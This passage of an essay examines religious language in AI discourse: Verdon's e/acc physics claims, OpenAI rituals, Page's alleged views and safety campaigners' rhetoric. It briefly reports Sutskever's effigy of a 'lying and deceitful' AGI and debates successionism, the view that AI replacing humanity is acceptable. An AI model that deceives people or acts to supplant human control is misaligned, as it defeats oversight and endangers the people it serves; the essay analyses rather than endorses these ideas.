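In a 2015 article, England also cautioned that a structure that absorbed a great deal of energy while it formed may not keep absorbing it. A singer's note can make a wine glass vibrate in tune, but the likeliest result may be "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". England concluded that nobody can assume in general that dissipation will keep rising, but Verdon's first step assumes something very close to that.

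His second step, about copying, has its own difficulty. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, derived the minimum heat that anything must release when it copies itself, but this minimum gives no reason to expect that copying will happen. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, judged that the work rested on "credible physical principles" and took one consequence to be that a replicator which dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, rejects the usual reading of England's bound. He argues that replicators decay into separate waste products rather than back into the ingredients they grew from, so growth and decay are independent processes and no universal law ties their speeds to dissipation. Even the modest version of what Verdon calls "more optimal"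 is therefore in dispute.

### From a petri dish to the universe

England's equation applies to a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings while an outside force does work on it. Examples include a petri dish that someone keeps warm and shakes regularly, and the Earth, which receives sunlight and radiates heat into space. The equation does not apply to the universe as a whole, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* makes this point against Verdon. England's theory therefore cannot support the literal claim that the universe favours anything.

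Verdon could instead apply his claim to smaller systems such as planets. The essay offers Mercury as a counterexample, because it has no life but turns about as much sunlight into heat as the Earth does. Mercury's radius is 0.38 times the Earth's, so it presents about 14 per cent as much area to the Sun, but each square metre gets between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight. In total, Mercury receives between two thirds and one and a half times as much sunlight as the Earth.

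This refutes the inference from "life dissipates energy" to "energy flow leads to life". It doesn't refute England, who never said that dissipation alone produces life. His equation has three terms besides dissipation, and it compares two futures of one system, not two planets with different chemistry. Even with the equation, scientists have to study a planet's chemistry to find out whether it will produce life.

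The essay also considers a tree in a patch of soil. If the tree died, sunlight would heat the ground directly and produce about the same entropy, so the heat term hardly favours the tree. One reader objected that a tree may well dissipate more than bare soil. Another suggested drawing the boundary around a volume of air a hundred metres up, which most sunlight passes straight through. Something that caught the light there would have an advantage, even though the ground below would have absorbed the light anyway. These objections are reasonable, and they show that the tendency appears or disappears depending on where someone draws the boundary, which makes it a poor candidate for a cosmic will.

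If the goal were to increase entropy, life would also be a bad way to do it. Black holes hold most of the entropy of ordinary objects in the universe, and a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. The essay calculates that throwing a bacterial colony's food into any realistic stellar black hole would create more entropy than letting the bacteria eat it, no matter how many generations they multiplied for. Verdon might reply that he wants free energy turned into "utility" rather than wasted, and the *Notes* do say this in places. But "utility" does not appear in England's equation, so the physics gives no reason to maximize it.

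Intelligence and capitalism do not appear in the equation either. Perunov and colleagues give sand dunes, snowflakes and hurricanes as possible examples of structures that are well adapted in their sense. Verdon extends the idea to stock markets by analogy, and each step in that analogy needs its own evidence.

### Why a tendency is not a reason

Even if the physics worked and matter tended strongly toward larger and smarter civilizations, it would not follow that people ought to help. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts alone cannot settle what ought to be the case without a premise about what is good. The LessWrong essay gives the example of nature's long "penchant for infant death", which nobody thinks parents should have respected.

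The essay also argues that if the universe's tendency were as impossible to resist as gravity is for someone thrown out of an aeroplane, there would be no need for a movement to accelerate it. If people can resist it, they need a reason not to, and the tendency itself is not one.

A commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the soil. Verdon could answer that the universe prefers intelligence, and the woman has more of it than the soil does. But that answer shows that he values intelligence for its own sake and would disobey the universe if it preferred soil.

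His defenders do best when they accept this and stop claiming cosmic authority. One of them, whose remarks a LessWrong user posted in a discussion of Verdon, argued that many effective altruists already believe that humans have no special moral status and that the best action produces the most well-being. Someone who believes both should not object in principle to a future in which conscious machines outnumber or outlast people. This is a good argument against those effective altruists, though not against anyone who thinks human lives matter in their own right. The defender called e/acc a philosophy of "alignment by default" because it assumes that markets will produce AI that has no reason to kill anyone. If that assumption is false, a person can share all of Verdon's values and still want AI to slow down.

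Another reply, which Verdon does not spell out but whose parts appear in the *Notes*, appeals to cultural selection. The argument is that societies compete, and those that welcome growth and experiment will tend to outlast those that suppress them. People therefore have a practical reason to favour growth, whatever they value, because they need to belong to a culture that can survive. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Lonsdale gives e/acc itself a role in this competition when he introduces it as a "cultural counterforce" to doomers and opponents of growth.

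This is much better than an appeal to thermodynamics, because it starts from what people already want. A peaceful society that cannot defend or feed itself will not keep its peaceful values for long. But the argument treats growth as a means to an end, and a society can have too much of it. One LessWrong commenter observed that the entity most inclined to grow is usually called "cancer", and that it tends to kill its host. Cultural selection also gives humans no reason to build their own replacements. If growth is meant to carry human values into the future, a future with growth but without humans or their values is a failure. Verdon can call that future a success only by relying on his earlier claim that machine consciousness would be worth as much as ours, which selection cannot establish.

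The complaint about evidence is therefore well founded in Verdon's case, because he is far more confident than England's physics justifies. The complaint about values applies to some e/acc supporters more than others. Verdon was willing to let intelligence leave the human form behind, which is close to successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, but many people who used the e/acc label did not have this in mind.

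### The "thermodynamic God" and the debates

The day after Forbes identified Verdon, Pirate Wires (2023) attacked the magazine for exposing an "anonymous tech positivity account". Mike Solana, who runs Pirate Wires, also disputed Forbes's description of e/acc, denying that it was a cult and directing the accusation at effective altruism instead. He wrote that e/acc was "not a cult (as Effective Altruism, for example, increasingly appears to be)", and not even a movement, just a funny meme in favour of technology.

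Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who thinks AI may well kill everyone, returned the accusation. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Mowshowitz (2023) objected to the exposure of Verdon, writing that nobody should reveal a person's name even if that person wants to wipe out everything of value for the sake of a "thermodynamic God". But he called Solana's description of the movement as a meme "gaslighting", arguing that its followers treat everyone who disagrees as an enemy, put badges of loyalty in their biographies and have written several manifestos.

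One of his readers pointed out that groups of people who share a meme do all of these things. The reader was right, and Mowshowitz's list would also fit most political campaigns, including some that want to stop AI. Mowshowitz gave a more specific example of hostility, reporting that Verdon had responded to a proposed debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel by accusing Patel of promoting worthless cryptocurrencies. That is a fair criticism of Verdon's manners, but it has no bearing on whether he is devout.

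In the same post, Mowshowitz made the far more serious allegation that Verdon supported actions he thought would probably kill all humans, and considered this a good outcome. Mowshowitz added that in surveys, only about 15 per cent of people who used the e/acc label agreed with that position. Yudkowsky saw little to debate with Verdon, because he thought they expected the same results and disagreed only about whether to welcome them.

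Several commenters said that this misrepresented Verdon. They quoted his *Notes* on preserving the "light of consciousness", and one complained that Mowshowitz had spent more effort on what Yudkowsky thought Verdon believed than on what Verdon had written. They also identified a factual disagreement that Yudkowsky's summary had missed. Verdon expects conscious AI to outcompete unconscious AI, but safety advocates see no reason to count on that. Both sides discussed this question without religious language. One commenter asked for evidence on both sides and got none.

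Spoken debates had some of the same effect. Liron Shapira, who thinks that AI will probably end in disaster, argued with Verdon and other e/acc founders on Twitter in September 2023. In Doom Debates' *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025), he summarizes their position as the view that a dangerous superintelligence would be an "illegal exception" to the rule that faster technology is always best for humanity. Shapira is accusing them of being dogmatic about a specific rule, so an opponent can respond by showing that e/acc accepts some exceptions to it, or that AI is not one of them.

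Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, debated Verdon for three hours in *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), a podcast episode released that February. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, found it civil and useful. By his account, Leahy spent most of the first two hours examining what Verdon believed, and the two men turned out to have similar views of how the world works. Verdon admitted that he valued things other than free energy and growth for their own sake. This concession matters more than anything he tweeted about religion, because it means he has to say how much growth is worth when it threatens the other things he values, and he cannot settle that by appealing to the will of the universe.

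Mowshowitz complained that Verdon kept moving between reasonable claims and much bolder ones, and Verdon and Leahy accused each other of "bait and switch". Religious language returned in a footnote to the write-up, where Mowshowitz said he could not tell whether Verdon "also worships the God of Civilization". It is a good joke about Verdon's inconsistency, but it gives readers who skipped the debate the impression that Leahy had exposed a worshipper, when he had got Verdon to admit that growth is not everything.

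Good relations did not last. Leahy had said that every society limits competition and ultimately backs those limits with force, which is an ordinary description of how laws work. According to Mowshowitz, Verdon later told his followers that Leahy had called for violence. One LessWrong commenter worried that safety advocates were being drawn into a "culture-war-like tribal conflict" with e/acc and proposed that the advocates also publicly correct bad arguments from their own side.

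### E/acc in 2026

Verdon still speaks for e/acc and still explains it in terms of physics. In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview recorded for the documentary *Machine God*, the chapter on his physics framework lasts almost 23 minutes. The episode's subtitle, "Machine God of Loving Grace", continues the religious joke after the Twitter account's initial fame. His company, Extropic, is developing computer chips that work with probabilities instead of fixed ones and zeros.

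Some of his opponents now call themselves accelerationists as well. In a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, he debated Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, who defends "d/acc". Buterin wants technology to advance, but more carefully, so that nobody concentrates too much power or loses control of AI. The two disagree about whether people can steer acceleration, which is also the main question the *Notes* raise about regulation, and either man could be wrong about it without being a heretic.

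The movement's support for Donald Trump has worked out less well. Many accelerationists backed him in the hope of faster development. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applies e/acc's own insult for people who slow technology down ("decel") to Trump, and blames effective accelerationists for the damage to their cause. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein had given a similar warning in October 2023, when he called this style of futurism "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice" because contempt for most of society would turn people against growth (Fortune, 2023). Verdon's tone had not softened by November 2026, when he wrote in a post that the Democratic Party was allying with "Islamo-Communists" to destroy the United States.

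## Religious language and rituals at the AGI companies

Andreessen and Verdon want AI to advance quickly, but neither runs a company whose goal is AGI. The counter-charge against the companies with that goal relies on a handful of stories: a church with an AI as its god, a chant and a burning effigy at OpenAI, a blog post by Sam Altman about creating religions, and an argument between Elon Musk and a founder of Google over whether humans matter more than machines. Some of these stories are well sourced, but others have been exaggerated as people repeated them. Even in the true ones, the people involved may only have been joking or raising money.

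### The literal believers

Way of the Future, Anthony Levandowski's church, comes closest to literal religion, since its registered purpose included "worship". Levandowski told Wired in 2017 that AI would "effectively be a god", though not one that makes lightning or causes hurricanes. He asked what else people would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. An atheist could accept that argument, because "god" here means only a great intellect. He went further in November 2023, when he announced the church's return on a Bloomberg programme. By Epstein's account, he spoke of things that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything" and might guide people as God would.

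Levandowski probably meant this, but the church was small. When he closed it in February 2021, he gave its remaining funds, a little over $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. In 2023 he claimed that a "couple thousand people" were joining him. The church supports the complaint about values, at least against Levandowski, but it is weak evidence about the AGI companies because he became known and wealthy through self-driving cars and never led an AGI lab.

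Other literal believers fitted AI into a faith they already had. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon theologian who runs a company selling health supplements, told Epstein that he considered the resurrection of the dead and the technological singularity "the same thing". In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine decided that LaMDA, the company's language model, was sentient. Parry's *they want (you) to believe* quotes Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* on his reasons: Lemoine was a mystic Christian priest who thought God could choose to give a machine consciousness. Neither man worshipped a computer. Google rejected Lemoine's claim and later dismissed him, which suggests the company did not share his faith.

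Ray Kurzweil, a computer scientist, has predicted since the 1990s that people will merge with machines. In *AI apocalypse?*, an Associated Press article, Fauria (2025) asked him whether AI was his religion, and he "eventually conceded" that it was. He explained that his expectations about technology shape what he does and how he feels about being alive. That makes AI his religion in Tillich's broad sense, which would also cover many people's devotion to their children or their political party.

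### The chant and the effigy

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until he left in 2024. MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?* hedges the best-known story, writing that he "is said to have led" chants of "Feel the AGI!" at team meetings. Hao and Charlie Warzel had reported a chant at the company's 2022 holiday party in The Atlantic in November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. They also reported that employees had made a "Feel the AGI" emoji for their internal chat. Willison's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* noted at the time that the article drew on Hao's research for her book, so the article and the book are not independent sources.

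A chant at an office party resembles a sales rally at least as much as a church service, and an emoji suggests that the staff found it funny. The phrase "feeling the AGI" also has an ordinary meaning. In the LessWrong discussion *What is the best / most proper definition of “Feeling the AGI” there is?*, one participant applied it to people who can draw sensible conclusions about what AGI would do to the world, as opposed to those who picture only a better chatbot and a few lost call-centre jobs. By February 2025 Altman was using the phrase to advertise GPT-4.5. BGR's *Sam Altman says GPT-4.5 feels like AGI* (2025) noted that he had recently told people to stop hyping the model as AGI.

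According to Hao's book, Sutskever burned a wooden effigy at a company retreat and again at a later one. Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025), a reprint of a Mashable interview, quotes her description. The effigy stood for an AGI that OpenAI had believed to be good and "aligned", meaning that its goals matched human ones, until the company discovered it was "lying and deceitful". Sutskever said OpenAI's duty was to destroy it.

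This was a ritual, and Durkheim would have recognised it as a way of binding a group to a shared moral rule, in this case that employees must be ready to destroy their own creation. Sutskever was acting out the safety movement's central fear, an AI that seems friendly until it is too late, so citing the scene as proof that OpenAI worshipped machines reverses its meaning. The scene shows that he took the danger seriously, but not whether he had good grounds to.

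Sutskever also told colleagues in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." VICE reports that a researcher asked whether he was serious and that he stood by the plan, adding that nobody would have to go in. VICE's headline mentions "the rapture", the moment when some Christians expect Christ to carry the faithful up to heaven. One of Hao's unnamed sources made that comparison, saying that Sutskever and others expected AGI to bring about a rapture, "literally". Sutskever's own reasoning, as Fortune (2025) relays it, was that governments would badly want the technology and the scientists who built it would need protection. He may have been wrong about that, but a fear of spies and armies explains a bunker better than a belief in the rapture does.

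### Altman on companies and religions

Altman's short blog post *Successful people*, written in 2013, two years before he co-founded OpenAI, repeats a saying he heard from the technology executive Qi Lu, which ends "The most successful people create religions." Altman adds that the best founders start with a cause rather than a plan for a business. They want to build "something closer to a religion", and eventually find that a company is the most convenient way to do it. He thinks this is largely why big companies seldom come from "pivots", in which a start-up drops its first idea for another.

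Altman's post gave advice to start-ups and doesn't mention AI. Hao opens her book with the saying. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she gave his conclusion as "the best way to build a religion is actually to build a company". This is close to what he wrote, but it omits "something closer to" and makes a remark about commitment sound like a plan to start a religion.

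The post is still relevant to the later founding of OpenAI. Hao argues that Altman could not outspend Google, which had a long head start and already employed many of the best researchers. He therefore made OpenAI a nonprofit with a mission, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", partly to attract people he could not attract with money. If she is right, Altman understood early how useful devotion is to an employer. This is evidence of salesmanship, which fits poorly with the counter-charge, because someone can study how religions recruit without believing in one.

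Fauria lists Altman's later phrase "magic intelligence in the sky" as an example of language once reserved for the divine. It comes from a 2023 interview with the Financial Times, in which Altman was explaining that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services were all channels for selling one product, intelligence. "The sky" was presumably a play on cloud computing. A sentence of his from June 2025 sounds more devotional: "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence." Parry, who quotes it, compares Altman to a street preacher with a pamphlet about the rapture. The sentence is phrased as a blessing, but Altman is hoping for an uneventful time, whereas a preacher of the rapture predicts upheaval.

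### What Hao heard inside OpenAI

*Empire of AI* deserves more weight than the anecdotes people quote from it. Hao spent three days at OpenAI in 2019 and, according to Australian Book Review, conducted more than 150 interviews with over ninety current and former employees and executives. She is a severe critic of the company. OpenAI discussed cooperating for about six months and then declined, and shortly before publication Altman recommended two other books about himself and OpenAI. The book contains at least one large mistake. According to its encyclopedia entry, Hao admitted in November 2025 that she had confused units and overstated a Chilean data centre's water use a thousandfold. That is a reason to check her figures, but it has little bearing on what employees told her.

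Her main finding about belief was that the AI company employees she met were sincere when they talked of utopia and extinction. She had started with the usual sceptical theory, that they talk this way to make their product sound powerful, which makes her a fairly good witness to their sincerity. Some employees' voices shook when they described AI killing their families, and others were just as sure of paradise. One told her that once AGI arrived it would be "game over, like, the world will be perfect".

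Hao then asked one of the believers, a researcher, how AGI would feed people who have no food now. He wasn't sure, but he thought it might help the middle class. When she pressed him, he said that AGI would create trillions of dollars and "we can just give them cash payouts". He does not seem to have had an answer when she asked who would pay. This exchange supports the complaint about evidence better than any chant does, because the researcher was certain of the outcome but had barely thought about the steps. It is one conversation, and other researchers might have answered better, but Hao says that neither the optimists nor the pessimists she questioned could tell her exactly how their future would come about.

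She concludes that AGI is "a faith-based idea". In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she argues that scientists don't agree on what intelligence is, and cites a 2025 survey in which about three quarters of long-standing researchers outside industry did not think the field was on the path to AGI. The lack of agreement is weaker evidence than she thinks, because people can produce things without a theory of how they work, as they did when they bred dogs for thousands of years before genetics. She also quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans" at most economically valuable work. That definition may have faults, but people can test whether systems meet it by giving them work to do.

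Events have also weakened Hao's argument. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Windows Central reports Altman's similar claim that AGI may already have "whooshed by". Both men were describing their own product, but customers can try it rather than take their word for it. The people who joined OpenAI in 2015 were betting on thin evidence, but their forecast of what machines would be able to do has turned out well. However, Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and a company's claim that AGI has arrived is hard to refute if the company cannot define it. Hao's question about who will pay for the food also remains unanswered, even as the models become more capable.

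Her account of how the beliefs spread is plausible. She told Big Think that people she had followed for years changed their views dramatically after joining OpenAI, because everyone they spoke to each day believed the same things. As in any close community, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for those beliefs than it seems. But OpenAI's staff has also changed. Fortune (2024) reported that hundreds of employees had arrived since late 2022, often from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier staff had come from AI research and safety. Her account of what employees believed in 2022 may not fit most of the people who work there now.

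Hao's religious comparison also covers any safety advocates who quote her. Her chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025) describes effective altruism's "cultlike fervor" and says that those who fear AGI and those who long for it were "preaching from the same bible".

### Larry Page and the successors to humanity

People who make the complaint about values usually cite Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, as someone who would put machines above people. The evidence comes mostly from Musk, once a close friend of Page. The two argued about AI over several years. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) begins its history of the AI race at Musk's three-day birthday party in July 2015, where Page was a guest.

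Musk's most quoted version comes from a Fox News interview in April 2023, in which he said Page wanted "digital superintelligence, basically a digital god, if you will, as soon as possible". The words "if you will" show that Musk chose the image himself. But a tweet that Futurism reproduced attributed it to Page, saying he had told Musk he wanted to build a "Digital God". Musk also said in the interview, according to Business Insider, that he thought Page believed "all consciousness should be treated equally, whether that is digital or biological".

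Musk gave a more damning version of the story in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose. He said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Page then called him a "speciesist", someone who favours his own species as a racist favours his own race. Fortune (2026) observed that Musk attributed OpenAI's entire origin to this insult.

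Musk was under oath, but he had reasons to tell the story this way. His lawsuit presented him as the man who had founded OpenAI to protect humanity. By his own account in court, he had also fallen out with Page, who refused to speak to him again after he recruited Sutskever to OpenAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told". It also reports that Musk told the court AI must stay out of the hands of anyone trying to make money on it, and later acknowledged that his own AI company was for-profit.

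The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue, supports part of Musk's account. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, he also reports that Page called Musk a speciesist. But in Tegmark's account, Page thought that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution and that letting digital minds go free would almost certainly turn out well. That is far from saying that human extinction would be fine. Tegmark was hardly hostile to Musk, who had given $10 million to his institute's research programme. Both men therefore report the insult, but only Musk reports the remark about extinction, and neither account comes from Page himself.

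If Page does think that conscious machines would matter as much as people, he holds an ethical view about which minds count, and that view requires no god or ritual. It also does not imply that replacing humanity would be acceptable, just as thinking that foreigners matter as much as one's neighbours does not imply that foreigners may kill those neighbours.

Successionists do take the further step. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market-research firm, uses the phrase "worthy successor" for a future intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should be glad to let it, rather than humanity, determine the future. A machine that killed everyone and felt nothing would not qualify. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), argued in a 2023 talk that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare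 for this without fear. Like Verdon, both men defend serious positions in public, and their positions are the best evidence for the complaint about values. Critics can condemn these positions as monstrous without calling them religious.

Views that favor AI succeeding humanity are not the policy of the large laboratories. OpenAI promises in its mission to benefit humanity, and several leading figures in the industry reject succession outright. Musk calls the view he attributes to Page "insane". Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, proposed in November 2025 to build a "humanist superintelligence" that would stay under human control and serve people. Companies can break such promises or fail to control what they build, but carelessness about human survival is different from indifference to it. Critics who accuse an AGI company of indifference need evidence about the people who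 run it.

### Objections from inside the industry

Some of the sharpest remarks about religion at AI companies come from the people who run them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said on a podcast in 2024 that when people in the industry talk about building "this one true AI", it is "almost as if they think they're creating God or something". Fauria points out that Zuckerberg was promoting Meta's own AI at the time. He objected to a single AI that one company controls, and a year later he announced that Meta would build "personal superintelligence" for everyone.

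Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, told the New York Times in April 2024 that his rivals' fascination with superintelligence was "very religious". Hogg (2025), in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, quotes him: "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God." Mensch said he was a strong atheist and continued, "So I don't believe in AGI." This is a bad argument, because atheists doubt that a supernatural being made the world, and their reasons have no bearing on what engineers can build. Mensch did expect AI to change people's jobs within about two years. Hogg suggests he had a commercial motive, since he wanted Europe to regulate AI lightly, and this is easier to ask for if the frightening forecasts are superstition.

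Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2023 that he sometimes thought a lot of the "breathless enthusiasm for AGI" was "misplaced religious impulses" in people who had grown up in a secular culture. The remark covers his own colleagues and perhaps himself, which makes it more credible than a jab at a competitor. It is still a guess about where the enthusiasm comes from, and he offered it as a passing thought. If he is right, people should distrust their excitement and look again at the evidence. He evidently did not conclude that AGI was a fantasy, since he went on helping to build it.

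Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has objected to religious thinking twice, from opposite directions. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* criticises AI company leaders, and public figures who warn about AI risk, for talking as if their mission were to bring about the world after AGI single-handed, like a prophet leading a people to salvation. He thought it dangerous to treat practical goals in religious terms. The same essay predicts that most diseases will be defeated and billions of people will escape poverty, perhaps within five to ten years of powerful AI, and a reader could reasonably find that prophetic. Amodei would reply that he gives reasons for each field and attaches dates, so people will be able to tell if he was wrong.

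In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warned against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He complained that some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Amodei makes this complaint about evidence while believing that the danger is real. His position is also convenient for the head of a company that sells AI while warning about it, because it makes people on either side of him look like fanatics.

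Avital Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff, writes in *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* that AI researchers "building God" is "a running joke" at parties in the San Francisco area, and that nobody she has met means it literally. Anyone who reports the joke as a sincere belief makes the same mistake as the critics who treated Verdon's term "meta-religion" as an admission of religious belief.

Balwit doesn't claim that religion is absent, though. She goes to churches and synagogues, prays without getting an answer she can be sure of, and wishes she had clearer moral guidance for work that may change the world. She rejects the popular theory that technologists who lost their faith are building an idol to fill the gap. In her case the work came first, and she started looking for God because it kept raising questions about what people are and what comes after them. She speaks for her employer's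 side, and one person's experience cannot refute a theory about thousands of people. But her experience shows that someone can help build powerful AI and feel a religious need without expecting the AI to satisfy it.

### Faith or a sales pitch

The need for money is the obvious alternative explanation for this language. The AI Now Institute's *AI Generated Business* (2024), a report by the journalist Brian Merchant, links the rise of AGI talk to the search for revenue. OpenAI launched in December 2015, the month the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates after seven years near zero, and the easy money of the previous decade did not last. A company with large costs and no obvious way to cover them needs a very big story about the future. A later AI Now Institute publication describes claims about AGI as central to the companies' "sales pitch for investment". The pitch has worked. Parry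 notes that OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 and $122 billion in early 2026, each a record for a private company.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and technology, noticed apocalyptic language about AI in the early 2000s and published a book on it, *Apocalyptic AI*, in 2010. He told Fauria that the language has hardly changed since then, but that "what was once very weird is kind of everywhere". Twenty years ago, he said, nobody got rich from the fantasy, whether or not it was true, but now there is "a financial incentive to Sam Altman saying AGI is right around the corner". Profit cannot explain why Kurzweil and others believed these things in the 1990s, but it explains rather well why so many executives repeat them today.

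The two motives can coexist in one person. Sutskever burned effigies, which earned him no money, and within a year of leaving OpenAI he had a start-up worth $30 billion. Hao says she finds it really hard to tell whether Altman believes or merely finds other people's beliefs useful. She compares the industry to the novel *Dune*, in which a mother builds a myth around her son to give him power and the son comes to believe it. The comparison describes well how a sales pitch might turn into a conviction, though nobody else can check whether this happened to Altman.

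Critics often accuse the same founder of being a zealot and a fraud, but the two would respond differently to outside pressure. Regulators and customers can influence a fraud in the usual ways, because he will drop the story when it stops making money, whereas a zealot may carry on at a loss. Hao told Big Think that when public doubts about progress grew after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, its developers "doubled down" and became more impervious to criticism. She takes this as a sign of faith, but one would also expect it from a company that had promised its investors AGI and had no other plan for paying them back.

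## Safety campaigners who say the companies are building a god

The stories about chants and effigies reached the public mainly through journalists. In 2024 and 2025, some prominent AI safety advocates began telling general audiences directly that the companies were trying to build a god. They included Max Tegmark, the physicist who heard Musk and Page argue; Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist widely known for the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*; and Connor Leahy, who debated Verdon. They wanted voters and governments to stop a race, and were not responding to any particular critic who had called safety advocates a cult.

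Unlike a sceptic such as Hao, these campaigners think the companies may well succeed, so they cannot accuse the founders of chasing a fantasy. Harris expects AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and now warns about AI, told Fauria that the technology "really is godlike". In *The Compendium* (2024), Leahy, Alfour and colleagues predict systems so powerful that AI is "best described as a god compared to humans".

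Musk once said that AI developers are "summoning the demon." Someone who tries to stop them because he fears the demon believes in it as firmly as they do. Likewise, campaigners who fear godlike AI share the companies' belief that it can be built. They can still object to the companies' values, on the grounds that nobody decent would want to build it, or call them reckless for thinking they can control it. The second objection does involve evidence, but about the narrower belief that the builders can control what they build.

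### Tegmark's four prophets

In 2025 Tegmark told the Associated Press that the heads of the four big American AI companies were "modern-day prophets with four different versions of the Gospel". He said they all tell the same story, that AI is "so dangerous and so scary that I have to do it". Tegmark agrees with them about the danger but mocks the conclusion they draw from it. Amodei, presumably one of the four, had similarly mocked AI leaders who talk like prophets leading a people to salvation.

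The executives answer that if a careless rival will build AGI anyway, a careful person might do some good by building it first. Whether they are right depends on how likely the rival is to succeed and how much safer the careful company would be, and calling the executive a prophet doesn't help answer either question.

Tegmark mostly avoids accusing the companies of believing in something unreal. He made that accusation only about Kurzweil's hope that people will merge with machines, saying the scientific case for it was "in no way stronger than the case for a religious afterlife". He can say this consistently because he doesn't share that hope. He wanted regulation that would keep AI a tool for curing diseases and raising productivity.

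He was less careful when he called the race some companies are running "quite fringe" and a "pseudoreligious pursuit". Some of the world's richest companies were in it, and Meta had just promised superintelligence to everyone. He also said that humans who play god come to a bad end in religious texts and Greek myths. Myths are poor evidence about engineering, and it is odd to cite religious texts while criticizing the race as pseudoreligious.

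Associated Press' *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* included his remark in a list of quotations from "key players", alongside Altman and Kurzweil, as another example of the trend, which is probably not how he wanted it used. Fauria's article opens by comparing Hinton to "a modern-day prophet", so it uses Tegmark's phrase for the people building AI to describe a man warning against it. The list ends with Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who compared the fear of AI to the fears that drive people into cults. Baker thought frightened people wanted "a one-size-fits-all global solution", which describes a campaign for a worldwide pause fairly well.

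### A sceptic visits the Center for Humane Technology

Harris runs the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit he founded with the designer Aza Raskin. In November 2024, Raskin and a colleague, Daniel Barcay, interviewed Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain who had just published a book on technology as a religion. In the interview, *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"* (Center for Humane Technology, 2024), Raskin and Barcay share the founders' expectations, but Epstein doesn't.

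Epstein didn't think anyone had enough evidence to say that AI would transform everything, and he wanted technologists to "hold off on Messianic savior claims" and go slower. Barcay replied that a claim can sound religious and still be true. Barcay later asked whether the real fear was that the enthusiasts "might be right". Epstein said he worried more that the distant future was distracting people from present harms, such as data centres that use scarce water near Mexico City. After saying goodbye to Epstein, Raskin told Barcay that the conversation had felt "a little too dismissive of the raw capabilities", and Barcay agreed.

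Barcay had a better objection to talk of gods. He feared that such talk would "obscure accountability", which is a concern whether or not superintelligence is coming. People who expect a god may try to appease it when they should be asking who designed it and whether they designed it well. This is a good reason to avoid the word, and it counts against the Center's own later episode title, *The Race to Build God*.

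Raskin warned that anyone who expects an infinitely good future can justify any amount of harm to reach it, as religions have justified crusades, and Epstein agreed. But the same argument applies to anyone trying to prevent an infinitely bad future, and Epstein had already said that "doomerism" resembled theological talk of hell. Safety advocates who use Raskin's argument therefore need to say what they would refuse to do to prevent extinction.

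### Harris and the "ego religious" motive

Harris took the accusation to a much broader audience in *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), an episode of The Diary of a CEO. When the host, Steven Bartlett, asked him what motivates the heads of AI companies, Harris said "It's like building a God" and added that the builder would also own the world economy and make trillions of dollars.

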